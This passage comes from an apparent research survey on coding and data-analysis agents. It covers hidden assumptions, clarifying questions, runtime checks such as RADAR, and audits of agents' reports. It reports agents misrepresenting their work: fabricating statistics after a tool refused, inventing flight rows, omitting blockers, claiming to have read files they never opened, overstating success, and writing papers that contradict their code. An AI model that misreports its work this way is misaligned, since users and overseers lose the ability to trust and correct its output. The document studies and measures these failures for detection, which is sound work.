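Wu argues that in code review, missing an assumption does more harm than listing a spurious one, because a developer can quickly reject an entry that doesn't fit the code. A missed assumption stays in the program, and a list that looks complete may discourage anyone from searching for it. This favours longer lists, as long as people still read them.

Some spurious entries are dangerous. In one of Wu's examples, the extractor listed the assumption that login tokens expire after an hour, but the code set no expiry. A developer who approved that entry would believe in a protection that doesn't exist. Wu suggests requiring the model to cite evidence in the code before listing a security assumption, and the same rule would suit the other categories.

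### Whether models ask when something is missing

A model can ask questions before it writes any code, instead of guessing and declaring the guess. *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) tests whether models do this. Wu and Fard rewrote the HumanEval problems by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, which gave 762 versions. One original problem is to write a function that returns a list "with elements incremented by 1", and it includes two examples. The incomplete version omits the examples and the words "by 1". Wu and Fard prompted each model to either write code or ask questions.

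More than 60% of the responses were code. GPT-3.5 and two of the four open models responded without code less than 20% of the time, and the best of the five did so 38% of the time. Incomplete requests drew more questions than ambiguous or inconsistent ones, but led to fewer correct programs.

Later models did not improve much at first. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, annotators deleted details from programming tasks and listed the questions needed to recover them, an average of 1.65 per task. GPT-5 asked an average of 0.70, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 with extended reasoning. The tested models were best at noticing missing units or a missing number of decimal places. They rarely asked how to break ties or what belonged in a collection, and when a task had three gaps, they almost never asked about all three.

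Some of the "necessary" questions may be unnecessary. In one task, a stack starts with 100 cards and a program processes at most 100 instructions, each adding or removing a card. The annotators deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack is never empty when a card has to be removed, but this follows from the two numbers. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts the remaining text, so asking a question would not have been the right remedy.

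*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same tasks. With a direct prompt, 59% of GPT-5.5's questions matched one on the annotators' list, but they covered only 15% of that list. Comparing sampled programs, as ClarifyGPT does, raised coverage to 29%, but only 20% of the model's questions then matched one on the list. The researchers ran the models at a low reasoning setting, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

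Their own method applies something close to Wu's third condition by running code. A model proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer. Software runs all six programs on the same seven or more inputs and accepts an output for an answer when two of that answer's three programs agree on it. The method keeps the question only if the two answers have different accepted outputs on at least one input. For the crates, answers of 4 and 5 would give 10 and 13 trips, so the method would keep the question. With GPT-5.5, 50% of the questions asked were on the annotators' list, and they covered 37% of that list.

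A question can be unimportant even if its answer changes the code's behaviour. For example, returning "13 trips" instead of "13" changes the output, but few users would want to be interrupted to choose between them.

Answers to a model's questions can greatly improve the finished software. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The models started with an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before they began coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking. Some of the gain came from details that no one could guess, such as the exact input format that the acceptance tests use. The instructions told the models to ask, so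 the results don't show how often they would ask unprompted.

After the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the request, the models still described it wrongly in 3–6% of cases. For 6–8% of all requirements, a model described the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the test for it. A model's correct description of what its program should do is therefore only moderate evidence of what the program does. An assumption list written from memory instead of from the code would have the same weakness.

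### When a model checks its own plan

A model could also review its plan before coding to try to catch bad assumptions early. In *Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each HumanEval problem, worked through the plan on the examples in the request, and then reviewed that working. Its plans passed these checks for about 155 of the 164 problems, and people judged 152 of those plans correct. In the remaining three or so, the check repeated the plan's error, and the resulting code was always wrong. Plans often left out capital letters or negative numbers, and a check that follows such a plan step by step leaves them out too.

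Three plans are little evidence, but another case suggests that an expected output from outside the model can break the pattern. The HumanEval task on digit sums, which does not explain how to treat minus signs, includes an example with the expected order. When GPT-4o worked through its plan on that example, its result kept disagreeing with the expected one, and it reached the limit on attempts without producing any code. It never worked out the rule, but the example made its error visible.

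Even much stronger models are poor at telling whether a program contains a mistake that its writer missed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) collected wrong programs that ten coding agents had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct program by the same agent for the same request. All ten models then reviewed the programs, including their own, without knowing who wrote them. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs, while GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

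This was a hard sample because the agent that wrote each wrong program had already missed its errors. The requests were also meant to be complete, and the most common mistake was breaking an existing feature, so the test provides little evidence about invented assumptions in particular. But when an invented assumption remains in finished code, its author has missed it too. After one outside message that verification had failed, with no details, the models repaired 28–60% of the newly failing tests in the next round of work, compared with 8–30% without the message.

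On long projects, people may not be able to review everything an agent has assumed. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes using agents to prove properties of an operating system, reports that full review is infeasible, especially when one agent directs many others. The team found it useful to ask a new agent to explain the project's status, problems and plan. This often revealed assumptions that had kept earlier agents from finishing a proof. A new agent has no earlier conversation to stay consistent with, though it can still pick up an assumption from the files.

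### Asking first or stating afterwards

Questions that a model asks before coding interrupt the user and can only cover gaps the model identifies in advance. A list of assumptions made from the code needs no answer and describes decisions the code actually contains, but someone has to read it. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, Wu had a model write the questions it would ask before coding. These matched the reference assumptions with an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.59 for a list made from the code. The scoring favours the list because a sensible question counts as an error if the code makes no decision on that point.

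The better choice depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Let *q* be the cost of answering a question and *r* the cost of reading an entry in a list. If the guess is wrong, with probability *p*, the user either notices and pays *w* for a correction, or overlooks it, with probability *m*, and suffers a loss *L*. Asking is cheaper when

*q* < *r* + *p*[(1 − *m*)*w* + *mL*]

Suppose answering a model's question takes one minute, reading an entry in its list of assumptions takes a tenth of a minute, half of all guesses are wrong, readers overlook one entry in five, and correcting a wrong guess takes a minute. If overlooking a wrong number of crates wastes an hour of driving, listing the guess takes 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 12) = 6.5 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If the guess is only about whether to print a bare number, and overlooking a mistake wastes a minute, listing it takes 0.6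 minutes on average. That is less than the minute needed to answer a question, so asking isn't worth the interruption.

A wrong assumption becomes harder to correct as more code depends on it. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, agents failed about twice as often on a request when the existing code beneath it already contained an unrepaired mistake. A list of assumptions is therefore much more useful before the next change than after twenty more.

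A model can also draft the code first and use the draft to decide what to ask. Wu and Fard had GPT-3.5 write a program, ask questions about the request based on that program, and then rewrite the program using the answers. The model asked questions far more often this way than when it had to choose between questions and code at the start, and more of its final programs were correct.

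## Data-analysis agents whose operations are checked as they run

In data analysis, many of the facts that matter are in files the agent can open, unlike the number of crates a shelf holds, which can't be learned by rereading the crates program. Software can therefore compare each step with the data as the analysis runs. Agents need such checks because they tend to continue the analysis even when the files lack something the question requires.

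In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions that could be answered from a set of spreadsheets and data tables, then altered the files to make the questions unanswerable. In some tasks they deleted a necessary column, blanked out values or removed a whole file. In others they entered two conflicting values for the same fact, or gave two different columns the same header. After a panel of ten experts checked the tasks, they had 1,205 unanswerable ones, which they gave to eight models equipped with Python and a command line. A model earned full marks for declining or asking for clarification for the right reason, and half marks for noticing the problem but answering anyway.

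GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 24.2%, compared with 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it still scored zero on about two-thirds of the tasks. Shi and colleagues inspected the responses that scored zero on one of their two datasets and found that 75% gave an answer without indicating any problem. The rest included empty responses and cases in which the model identified the gap but went ahead anyway. Scores rose when the prompts described the possible faults, but remained low.

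The models averaged 16.5% when information was missing and only 0.5% when it conflicted. This may be partly because code usually crashes when it tries to read a deleted column, whereas pandas, the usual Python library for tables, renames the second of two identical headers and continues.

### Where a value came from

A value's *provenance* is where it came from and the steps that led from there to the answer. In a sound analysis, every value comes from the request, a file or other source, or a calculation on those. If a value has no such origin, the model probably made it up.

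Provenance is easy to check when an agent only passes data on. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examines 1,275 replies in which a deployed flight-search agent listed results. In 1,245 of them, every row matched one that the agent's tools had delivered. Another 25 contained damaged versions of real rows, such as a flight BR62 that became BR68. In the last five, the agent had never received the table of flights payable with points, and it made up flights such as UA123 and JL789. Comparing each listed row with the delivered rows exposes both kinds of error. A simpler rule, which blocks a listing if its specific source table has not arrived, would have prevented all five inventions.

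Checking is harder when the agent calculates with invented values. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent was combining the results of published feeding trials. A web tool returned a message saying that one trial's figures were in images it could not read, and that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent then wrote average weight gains into its script, based on an assumed baseline of about 2,800 grams. It used these and some genuine figures to calculate effect sizes, including a "significantly negative" one with a *p*-value of 0.047.

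That *p*-value was calculated, so no source would be expected to contain it. A checker can find the fault only by tracing the calculation back to the numbers typed into the script. Someone reading the code could have found those numbers, because comments beside them contained the word "assuming", but the results alone would have looked like ordinary statistics. The paper describes outright invention of this kind as rare.

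### What RADAR records

Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a *runtime* (the software that carries out an agent's operations) that records each operation and can refuse to run it. This gives it an advantage over reviewing the finished answer because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, even when an analysis crashes, the crash often comes well after the step that caused it.

Before receiving any question, RADAR examines the available files and writes a Source Card for each. The card lists the file's parts, such as the sheets of a workbook, with their columns and typical values. It also records *coverage*, meaning whether the software read the whole file or stopped at a limit.

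When a question arrives, a model breaks it into the pieces of information it needs. RADAR then ranks groups of related files, such as one file per year, separately by name, columns, values and descriptive content. A group's score is the sum of

1 / (κ + rank)

over these rankings, where κ is a positive constant. A group that ranks high in several lists therefore comes out ahead, and the software never has to compare relevance scores from lists with different scales. A model makes the final choice among the leading groups.

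The agent then works by using eight *typed operators*, which are standard forms for operations such as loading a table, listing a column's values, running Python or submitting an answer. The Query operator runs a query in SQL, the standard database language, and requires the agent to name the input tables and the output. After each query, RADAR saves an *execution record* with the query, its inputs, and the output's columns and row count. Later steps can refer to that output by name, so the software can identify the data each step uses.

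These records allow RADAR to apply rules such as the following:

| What the agent does | When RADAR objects | What RADAR does |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on a text value | A complete list of the column's values does not include it | Rejects the query and returns the list |
| Uses a column name | No input table or earlier definition contains it | Rejects the query |
| Combines two tables of several rows each, with no rule for matching them | Always | Asks for a matching rule, or confirmation that the agent wants every combination |
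| Runs a filter or join that returns no rows | After it has run | Returns the empty result with a diagnosis |
| Submits an answer | It has the wrong type or lacks a required file | Refuses the answer |

If RADAR lacks the evidence for a rule, or the SQL is too unusual for it to analyse, it skips that rule and runs the query. When a query fails to run, a model may try to repair it, but RADAR rejects any repair that draws on different source data.

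### United States, USA and Canada

The rule for text values shows why coverage matters. Suppose a table has a column named `country`, and the agent asks for a list of its values. RADAR counts *d* distinct values and returns a list *L*. It treats the list as complete only if

0 < *d* ≤ τ and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

where τ is the longest list it will produce, |*L*| is the length of the list and |set(*L*)| is its length without repeats. Here *d* is 2 and the list is USA, Canada, so it is complete.

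The agent next submits a query with the filter `country = 'United States'`. Since the list is complete and the value is not on it, no row can match. RADAR rejects the query and returns the two listed values, so the agent can change the filter to `'USA'`. Without the rule, the query would run and find nothing, and a later step might report sales of zero.

A preview of a few rows could not justify the rejection. Suppose the table has 10,000 rows, of which 50 contain "United States" because one branch office writes the name in full. A random preview of 20 rows would miss all 50 about 90% of the time. The first 20 rows of a file sorted by branch could be even less representative. If RADAR rejected the filter on that evidence, the agent would be wrongly informed that the value was not in the data.

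The rule would still miss an error in the same table. The complete list of countries would contain USA, Canada and United States, so the filter `country = 'United States'` would pass. The query would then find 50 rows and leave out every American customer whom the other branches had entered as "USA". The rule only tests whether a value occurs, and recognizing that "USA" and "United States" mean the same country takes some knowledge of the world.

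The rule can also reject a faithful query. If someone asks how many customers are in Mexico and there are none, the filter `country = 'Mexico'` correctly gives zero, but RADAR would reject the query. The rule is therefore not a sound check as defined earlier. The error should do little harm, because the agent can see from the returned list that Mexico is absent.

### Twenty-five rows from two top-five lists

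In another of Yan and colleagues' examples, the task was to put two top-five rankings side by side. One agent combined the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so SQL paired every row of the first table with every row of the second. Only five of the resulting 25 rows paired entries of the same rank. The output showed no errors or blanks, and the agent delivered it.

RADAR stopped the same operation before it ran because both inputs had several rows and the query did not specify how to match them. The agent then paired the entries by rank, but RADAR did not determine that rank was the right basis. The agent would also have passed RADAR's check by matching the lists on another column or by confirming that all 25 combinations were intended.

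Joins can also lose rows. An inner join keeps only the rows with a match in both tables, and in one task it silently dropped a whole year from an agent's results. No rule blocked the join when RADAR ran the task, but the agent inspected its data and RADAR recorded the output, which showed that the year was missing and led to a repair.

### Which errors became rarer

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that has a model repeatedly check its plan and results. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, and delivered no answer on 24 tasks, compared with 84.

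The improvement varied widely by type of error. Transformation errors, such as the 25-row table, fell from 12.4% of delivered tasks (about 120 tasks) to 3.7% (about 38). Errors of scope or selection, in which the agent uses the wrong files, rows or columns, fell only from 17.6% of delivered tasks (about 171) to 15.6% (about 161). Scope errors made up about 42% of DS-STAR's silent errors and 56% of RADAR's.

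A bad transformation often leaves evidence in the data, such as extra rows or a missing year. RADAR can detect this by comparing the operation with its inputs, without information about the user's purpose. A scope error, such as using the wrong column, usually leaves no such evidence because the column exists and contains ordinary values.

*DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, describes a scope error that is easy to miss. An agent had to select records by educational requirement. It filtered the column named for that purpose, but its plan left out two other sources that the task required, so it analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. None of RADAR's rules would flag this, since the column is real, the filter matches thousands of rows and nothing is joined. Only someone who knew that the requirement could also appear elsewhere would notice that nearly a quarter of the records were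 missing.

Agents also include rows they should leave out. Shi and colleagues made a second set of changes that did not affect the right answer, such as reordering rows or renaming a column. Adding rows explicitly marked as non-observations was the most damaging change for all eight models.

Yan and colleagues sorted the errors themselves, giving each faulty run one main category, and they report no measure of agreement between judges. The categories can be hard to separate, since a join that drops a year is a faulty transformation but also leaves the analysis with the wrong scope. Still, the gap between the two trends is large, and some disagreement over labels would probably not remove it. The researchers also examined only runs that scored zero, so the totals exclude any silent error in an answer that earned partial credit.

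The rules account for only part of the gain. When Yan and colleagues switched off the runtime's checks, feedback and repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead started the agent with only file names and similar details, without extracts from the tables or documents, silent errors rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR's total. Showing the agent the relevant data beforehand mattered at least as much as checking its operations. Neither test measures the effect of the rejection rules alone, because the first also removed the feedback and automatic repairs.

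Even with its checks, RADAR was faster than DS-STAR on KramaBench, the benchmark with the most varied files. RADAR took 89 seconds per task and scored 0.723, while DS-STAR took 307 seconds and scored 0.484. Human experts scored 0.768. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model, RADAR scored 0.738 and the best of the other systems scored 0.610. On another benchmark, DABStep, RADAR solved 80.6% of the easy tasks and 47.1% of the hard ones, while DS-STAR solved 86.1% of the easy tasks and 22.8% of the hard ones.

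RADAR's rules would also miss the 4 in the crates program. They compare SQL with tables, and none of the rules that Yan and colleagues describe traces a number typed into Python code back to a source. Li and Hai's restricted format for optimization models addresses that problem more directly by forbidding most numbers that do not come from the request.

### Comparing the plan with the query

A checker can also compare a query with what the agent said it would do. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* proposes an *execution contract*, a structured list of the tables, filters, groupings and formulas that the agent commits to. Software can then look for each item in the SQL. This check would expose a mismatch like the earlier one over trial accounts without anyone needing to know the right answer.

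A contract can still leave out something important. The paper's sample contract is for finding the region with the highest revenue per active customer last quarter. It joins the customer and revenue tables, then divides total revenue by the number of distinct customers. It does not specify the type of join, so a query can match the contract whether it keeps or drops active customers who bought nothing. An inner join drops them. If a region has 100 active customers and 80 of them spent $8,000 in total, the average is $80 per active customer, but the inner join gives $100.

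The experiment used 100 database questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a public benchmark, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model. The model answered each question three times, once by writing SQL directly, once after writing a prose summary, and once after writing a contract. With the prose summary, 83 queries ran but only 67 passed a test of whether the answer followed from both the query and the summary. Without a summary, as many queries passed as ran, so the gap of 16 probably came from summaries that did not match the SQL.

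A second check compared the structure of each query with the benchmark's reference query, so it requires a known correct query. Of the 66 correct answers, 35 came from queries that failed this check. A query can be wrong and still give the right answer, for instance if it omits a filter for trial accounts in a database that currently has none. But the check also fails some valid queries that are written differently from the reference, so an unknown number of the 35 are false alarms.

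The published counts suggest that trusting only the queries that passed the structural check would not have improved accuracy. Across the three prompts, 31 of the 122 queries that passed the check (25%) gave the right answer, compared with 35 of the 127 that ran but failed it (28%). The paper's possible explanations for wrong answers from valid queries include ambiguous questions and reference answers that reflect only one of several defensible readings.

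The paper also recommends that an agent normally commit to its plan before seeing any data values, so that it cannot adjust the plan to fit a result it likes. The experiment did not test this advice, which conflicts with how RADAR works. An agent that sees only column names cannot know that the table uses "USA". The paper allows exceptions if the agent records what it looked at and how the plan changed, and looking up the spelling of a country is a good reason for an exception.

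### When the tool returns the wrong answer

All these checks rely on the tools to report the data correctly. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests what agents do when a tool runs normally but returns a false result. In its benchmark, ToxicBench, a program between the agent and its tools alters some results but leaves the source files unchanged. In one task, Store B has the highest revenue in the source table, at $450,000, but the agent receives a result that attributes this amount to Store A. The amount is plausible, so the agent can detect the swap only by checking the original rows.

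The agents could easily have looked at the tables, which had only 4 to 12 rows for numerical tasks and 3 to 6 for the others. Even so, on 118 tasks with an OpenAI model, the success rate of three agent frameworks fell from 92–99% with unaltered tool results to 59–67% with altered ones. The drop would probably have been larger if the alteration had reached the agent in every run, which it did not. On a smaller set of numerical tasks in the same frameworks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68–85% and GPT-5.4-mini solved 32–62%. Newer models have since replaced both.

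Tao and Yin then tried several remedies with Claude Haiku 4.5, with the program altering only the first suitable result:

| Method | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 s |
| A second attempt from scratch, whose answer replaces the first | 100% | 36 s |
| A second run told to check the first answer against the source | 90% | 34 s |
| The same, with a checklist of things to verify | 97% | 40 s |

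Starting again worked best, but the test favoured it because the tool was usually giving correct output again by the second attempt, so the agent only had to repeat the work. The automatic scoring may also explain the weak result for explicit checking. On a sample of 20 tasks, the software scored that method at 80%, while two human judges scored it at 100%, the same as starting again.

Checking was much less reliable when the tool could return false results repeatedly. In 1,572 runs of the three two-step methods, Tao and Yin found 101 in which the agent gathered new evidence after the false result and still gave the false answer. In most of these, the agent had not ignored a clear correction. Every relevant follow-up result was also false in 78 runs. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered result, but the software could identify the correct answer in such a result in only one run.

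A more controlled test on three public tables isolated the effect of the evidence. Every agent began with a false result. When the second stage returned accurate data, agents that restarted were right all 48 times, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 of 48 times. When the second stage also returned only false data, each group was wrong all 48 times.

An execution record would not have exposed the false figure, because it would correctly trace the figure to a tool call. A useful second check has to access the data differently, such as by reading the rows directly when the first result came from a summary. RADAR's lists of values and its query results both depend on the software that loads the tables, so a bug in that software could make a false value look consistent with the data.

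## Agents' reports compared with what the agents did

Checks on individual data operations run while the agent works, but many users see only the agent's initial plan and final report. Suppose an agent plans to look up the number of crates per shelf in a stock file and then calculate the van trips. The file is missing, so the agent writes `crates_per_shelf = 4` into its script. It reports that the 30 shelves hold 120 crates, which will take 10 trips. The report fits the plan, and a reader would naturally assume that the 120 came from the stock file. But the log contains a failed attempt to open the file, followed by a script that sets the number of crates per shelf to 4.

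Current models still leave out obstacles like this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention problems that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models often had the information and left it out.

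### How much of the work reaches the report

Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much agents leave out in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. They treated the agent's final message as its report, had a model split it into separate claims, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Their measure is

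omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, omission averaged 0.906, so agents reported on average about one in eleven of their actions. In the median session, the agent reported about one in twenty.

The matching rule explains much of this result. The median log had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and four claims could match at most 7% of 59 actions. A claim such as "updated all seven files" covers seven edits but counts as one match. In addition, many of the unmentioned actions are searches and file reads that few users would want to hear about.

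The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed validation. Simple rules could match a claim that named a file or command. For most of the others, a model classified whether the log supported the claim. The researchers then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of them, while the researchers accepted only 36. The verdicts agreed on 56% of the claims, barely more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the researchers rejected. One of those 63 was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through test files but never run them.

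Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. They kept the omission figure because lenient judging by the model can only increase the number of actions counted as mentioned, and so lower that figure.

Counting actions doesn't show whether the important ones are missing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, instead wrote 4,799 questions about failures, decisions, risks and progress in 37 coding tasks. They gave the same questions to a model with access to different amounts of the record:

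| What the model could read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The researchers wrote the questions from the full record, which favours that record to some extent. Even in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, reports at the end trailed the full record by 35 percentage points. In one of these tasks, the agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error for some users when they next connected from another device, but a reader could not have learned this from the reports.

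When the researchers asked the agents themselves the questions, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. A user who asked where the 120 crates came from would therefore probably get a truthful answer, but nothing in the report would prompt the user to ask.

Briefly mentioning a problem did not help much either. Xu and colleagues took 99 facts that a report had mentioned too vaguely to answer a question and added another mention of each, but the scores did not change. Adding the supporting details raised scores by about 19 points compared with the mention alone. In the warehouse example, "I estimated some stock figures" would be a mention, whereas "I could not open the stock file, so I used 4 crates per shelf" gives the user a specific assumption to correct.

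### Reviews of files that nobody opened

A false claim about the work is worse than an omission, because it discourages the user from checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents make such claims. Twelve models were each given five review jobs: a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release payment software, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work. Each job involved 100 to 519 files, all of which fitted within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The prompts asked the agents to describe the scope of their reviews and did not pressure them to lie.

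The scoring has two stages. First, software that uses no model finds every line that appears in only one file. It counts a file as opened if at least one of its unique lines reached the agent through a tool, including through a *subagent*, a second agent that does part of the work for the first. If the agent left any file unopened, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compares the agent's final message and saved report with the list of opened and unopened files. It decides whether the agent disclosed the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything.

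The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files. The table shows the results of 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

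Agents left files unopened in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they hid or denied this. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Another, running Claude Fable 5, claimed a "full read" of about 100 infrastructure files but had skipped 22, including the one with the planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The unread files are probably the cause, since agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% otherwise. Agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more, but many of those runs were on the proofs, where the defects were harder to spot. Differences between the jobs may also affect the 1.8 figure. A user who receives an honest partial review still knows that someone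 has to check the rest.

A true statement can also mislead. An agent running GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent had read only 136 of the modules.

In an experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to use subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%, which the researchers take as evidence that delegation does not improve honesty. The number of misleading reviews still fell, from 276 to 183, so delegation helped users overall.

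### How far to trust the OverclaimBench figures

The benchmark counts a proof as read if the agent received at least one line of it. An agent running GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs, and the claim was scored as true although the agent had read only 57% of the lines. If "read" means reading to the end, the true rate of overclaiming is therefore higher than the benchmark's figure.

Smyth and colleagues ran the judge model eight times on each incomplete review, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the reviews. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a full review or just not mentioned that its review was incomplete, which does not affect the 80% figure. The judge is still a possible weakness because it can make the same mistake in all eight runs.

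The choice of jobs matters more. The researchers designed the five jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them large and scattered because simpler sets of files "did not reliably elicit the behavior". The figures therefore apply to long, tedious reviews. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups, in 12 runs each, on small coding tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. Most of the set-ups had no run in which they both took the shortcut and reported the job as done.

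Measured rates of misleading reports in ordinary use also depend heavily on what counts as misleading. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. A study that counted any false or unsupported claim found such claims in more than a third of reports.

### Checking a report claim by claim

That study, by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, also draws on SWE-chat. The researchers first collected cases in which a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

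| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it would start normally. It hung. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder contained 10. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of a silent recording, though its tests had not isolated that component. |
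| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported its fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version. |

The faulty explanations come closest to invented assumptions, because the agent presents a guess about the software as fact. Overstated success often rests on a hidden premise too, for example that a plugin which works with the stand-in will also work with the real program. The shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so they leave out false premises that nobody challenged.

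To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers took 435 other reports and compared every claim with the log. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not run a test.

They then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to automate this comparison. It splits a report into claims, looks for evidence in the log, and checks for errors in the four categories. In a test on 2,356 claims, 91% of those it flagged were unfaithful, and it flagged 87% of all the unfaithful ones. These rates imply that it caught about 420 of 483 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 42 others. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the same reports and logs, it caught about 288 and wrongly flagged about 78 others.

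In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a particular file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. The human annotators accepted the claim. Whether that inference is safe depends on how much a reader may take for granted, and the common-sense axioms in the logic puzzles raised the same difficulty.

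The accuracy figures depend on the researchers' own annotations, which one of them made and another verified. The figures exclude claims that the log could neither confirm nor refute, but a user who ran the detector on a new report would have to deal with such claims too.

*MCAIR* (2026) found that model judges often did slightly better with only the last 30% of a log than with the whole log, perhaps because the rest contains errors and abandoned drafts that distract them. But reading only the end would be a risky way to check for invented assumptions. If the agent typed in the number of crates at the second step, the end of the log might contain only the 120.

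### Plans that the agent did not carry out

Reviewers can also compare an agent's actions with its plan, but departing from a plan is often sensible. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. Developers were no more likely to correct the agents' code after large departures from the plan than after small ones. A departure becomes a problem when the agent's report describes the plan instead of what the agent did.

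The researchers tested for this by reducing the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running. For a report *R* and another sequence *X*, they calculated

*C*(*R*, *X*) = longest common subsequence of *R* and *X* / length of *R*

A common subsequence is a series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, possibly with other steps in between. Their index is *C*(*R*, *P*) − *C*(*R*, *L*), where *R* is the report, *P* is the plan and *L* is the log. It is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits the file. If it reports all three steps, the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

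The index was positive in 39% of sessions and rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers conclude that reports drift back towards abandoned plans. But part of this correlation is built into the formula, so it is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, it also contains every step that the report shares with the plan, so the index cannot be positive. The more planned steps the log lacks, the higher the index can go.

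Inspecting finished work gives more direct evidence. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents each wrote 39 computer science papers, from idea and experimental plan to finished manuscript. The researchers compared the papers with the agents' plans, code and result files. They recorded a plan mismatch when, for example, the code never ran a comparison method named in the plan.

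| Agent | Planned experiments | Plan mismatch | Paper contradicts code or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 10.6 | 17.9% | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5.7 | 20.5% | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 13.2 | 33.3% | 77% |

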